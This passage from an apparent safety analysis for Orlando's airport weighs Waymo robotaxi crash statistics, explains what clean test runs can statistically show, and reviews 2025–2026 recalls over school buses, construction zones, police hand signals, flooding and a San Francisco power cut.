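The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a robotaxi safe. Waymo says it wants to measure the change from present conditions, which is probably the more useful comparison for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis.

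Two gaps in these studies matter for airports. Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, so the 95% figure does not apply to a fast trip on Orlando's Beachline Expressway. Teoh and colleagues excluded crashes in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways because police records usually omit them. Some airports put their robotaxi pickup points in garages, so the IIHS result is little help in judging how often cars bump into things there.

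### How many deaths would human drivers cause?

Waymo says it does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would cause about 3.0 to 3.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles, with a midpoint of 3.4.

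Chance has a large effect on such a small number. If 3.4 is the true average and deaths occur independently, the actual count would be between zero and seven about 98% of the time. Human drivers would get through the whole distance without a death about 3% of the time, because

e^(−3.4) ≈ 0.03

If one person had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, the best estimate would be a death rate 71% below the human one. But the 95% interval would run from 99% below to 64% above, so the cars could be deadlier than human drivers. Some crashes kill several people, which makes the true uncertainty wider.

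National figures are a poor match for Waymo's streets, but the IIHS data allow the same calculation for the areas where it operates. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion human miles in those areas. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. This vehicle count is higher than the number of deaths partly because two cars in the same crash count twice, as they do in Waymo's own analysis.

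Waymo's total for "serious injury or worse" implies that at most three of its cars were in fatal crashes, apart from any cases whose police reports it could not obtain. If all three crashes were fatal, the result would be unremarkable, since human drivers would do as well about 15% of the time. They would do as well less than 1% of the time if none were fatal. The number of fatal crashes would therefore be informative even now, and Waymo could publish it with a wide uncertainty interval.

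Waymo also points to its simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and a reconstructed crash cannot include problems that only a driverless car would cause.

### What a number of clean test runs can show

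Nobody has published the number of test runs at Orlando's airport. But it is easy to work out what a given number could show.

Suppose that each trip has the same probability p of an incident, and that trips are independent. The probability that n trips all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The largest value of p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

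After 100 trips without an incident, the incident rate could therefore still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. At Phoenix airport's volume of about 1,080 Waymo trips a day, 3% would mean about 32 incidents a day and 0.3% about three.

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But to show through test runs alone that incidents would happen less than once a month at Phoenix's volume, an airport would need about 100,000 trips without an incident. That is three months of all Waymo traffic in Phoenix, more than any airport could reasonably require before opening.

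The calculation also depends on what counts as an "incident". From a few hundred trips, an airport can learn quite a lot about the risk of blocked lanes like the one in the Las Vegas parking lot, but almost nothing about the risk of injuries. If each test run covers 15 miles, 1,000 runs cover 15,000 miles. By Waymo's benchmark, average human drivers would complete that distance without an injury crash about 94% of the time, so 1,000 runs without one would hardly distinguish Waymo from an ordinary driver.

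A test with one incident is still useful, but the limit rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Waymo called its Orlando runs "successful", which does not necessarily mean they were free of incidents. A thousand trips on the same road on quiet mornings provide less evidence than the formula implies, because they all test much the same conditions.

GOAA should therefore rely mainly on Waymo's record elsewhere to judge the risk of a crash. The test runs can show whether the map is right, whether the cars find the correct level of the terminal and whether they leave the kerb promptly. Such faults tend to show up often if they exist, so a modest number of trips will probably reveal them.

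### School buses

Waymo's crash record improved while federal officials were investigating several faults that had caused few or no crashes. The longest-running investigation concerns school buses, which drivers must not pass while their red lights are flashing and their stop arms are out.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reported that a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The Austin school district eventually documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

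Waymo traced the fault to a software release that had reached most of its cars in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this explanation and lists 12 citations but no collisions.

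Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. The recall required only that update, so no car had to visit a workshop.

The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA.

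The cause in January was different. A person had given the wrong answer, so a software fix for the first fault could have worked perfectly and still not prevented it. On 9 November, the same day as WFTV's report on the Orlando test runs, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

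### Closed lanes and police officers

Earlier in 2026, Waymo issued a recall because its cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software, according to NHTSA.

Those measures were not enough. The construction zone incident on Highway 101 happened on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Paoletto described a second incident, in which a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing all the lanes behind them (a "traffic break"). California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November.

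Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered Waymo's whole driverless fleet, and that cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says Waymo was still developing the fix for closed lanes. Waymo had apparently already released the update for hand signals. It is too early to know whether that update works, and the company's first attempt to deal with construction zones is a reason to wait for evidence.

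### Floods, a power cut and a child in the road

Waymo had another recall in 2026 because its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April as a temporary measure, but had not finished a permanent fix. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It is unclear whether that happened before or after the April update.

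The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness. A fire at an electrical substation left about 130,000 customers without power and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came at once that the replies were late. Cars waiting at junctions held up traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

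Afterwards, Waymo said it would improve its emergency procedures and give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. These changes do not seem to have had a comparable test since.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with no safety driver hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, said the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo seems to have announced a software change in response. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, so investigators need to find out whether the car was going too fast for a street full of children and double-parked cars.

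Waymo appears to have solved an older problem with minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It recalled 1,212 cars over these collisions in May 2025, after it had already updated the software, and NHTSA closed its investigation that July.

### Which failures matter most at an airport

The problem with hand signals is probably the most important one for MCO. Officers and kerb staff direct traffic at busy terminals, and a car that moves off too early could hit someone crossing while an officer holds traffic. The recall is so recent that Waymo may have finished its Orlando test runs with the old software. GOAA should ask whether Waymo has repeated them since the update.

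The San Francisco power cut delayed remote help across a whole city, but a closed airport exit could cause similar delays on a small scale if ten Waymos at one terminal all needed help at once. The January school bus case shows that a quick answer can also be wrong. An airport could reasonably ask how many requests Waymo's staff can handle at once and how they check what they see.

Construction closures are also a serious concern, although the recalls cover freeways and the fault may not occur on slower terminal roads. MCO's main approach roads are fast enough that GOAA should not assume the fault won't occur there. Those roads are also exposed to Orlando's summer storms, which makes the flooding recall more relevant there than in Phoenix.

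Hotel shuttles and rental car buses are common at terminals, though school buses are rare. The feature behind the first school bus fault is meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses, and if it misjudges a shuttle, a car could pull out while passengers are walking nearby. The Santa Monica crash shows the danger of similar places, with double-parked cars and children who are hard to see. Speeds at the kerb are lower, so injuries would probably be less severe.

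Ordinary test runs may never include these situations. A car could make 1,000 trips to MCO without meeting an officer who holds up a hand. GOAA could get better evidence by staging the situations, with an officer who stops the car, a lane that staff have just closed and several cars that need help at once. By the 3/n rule, if a Waymo obeyed an officer 100 times out of 100, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%, but the airport would at least have tested the fault that led to the recall.
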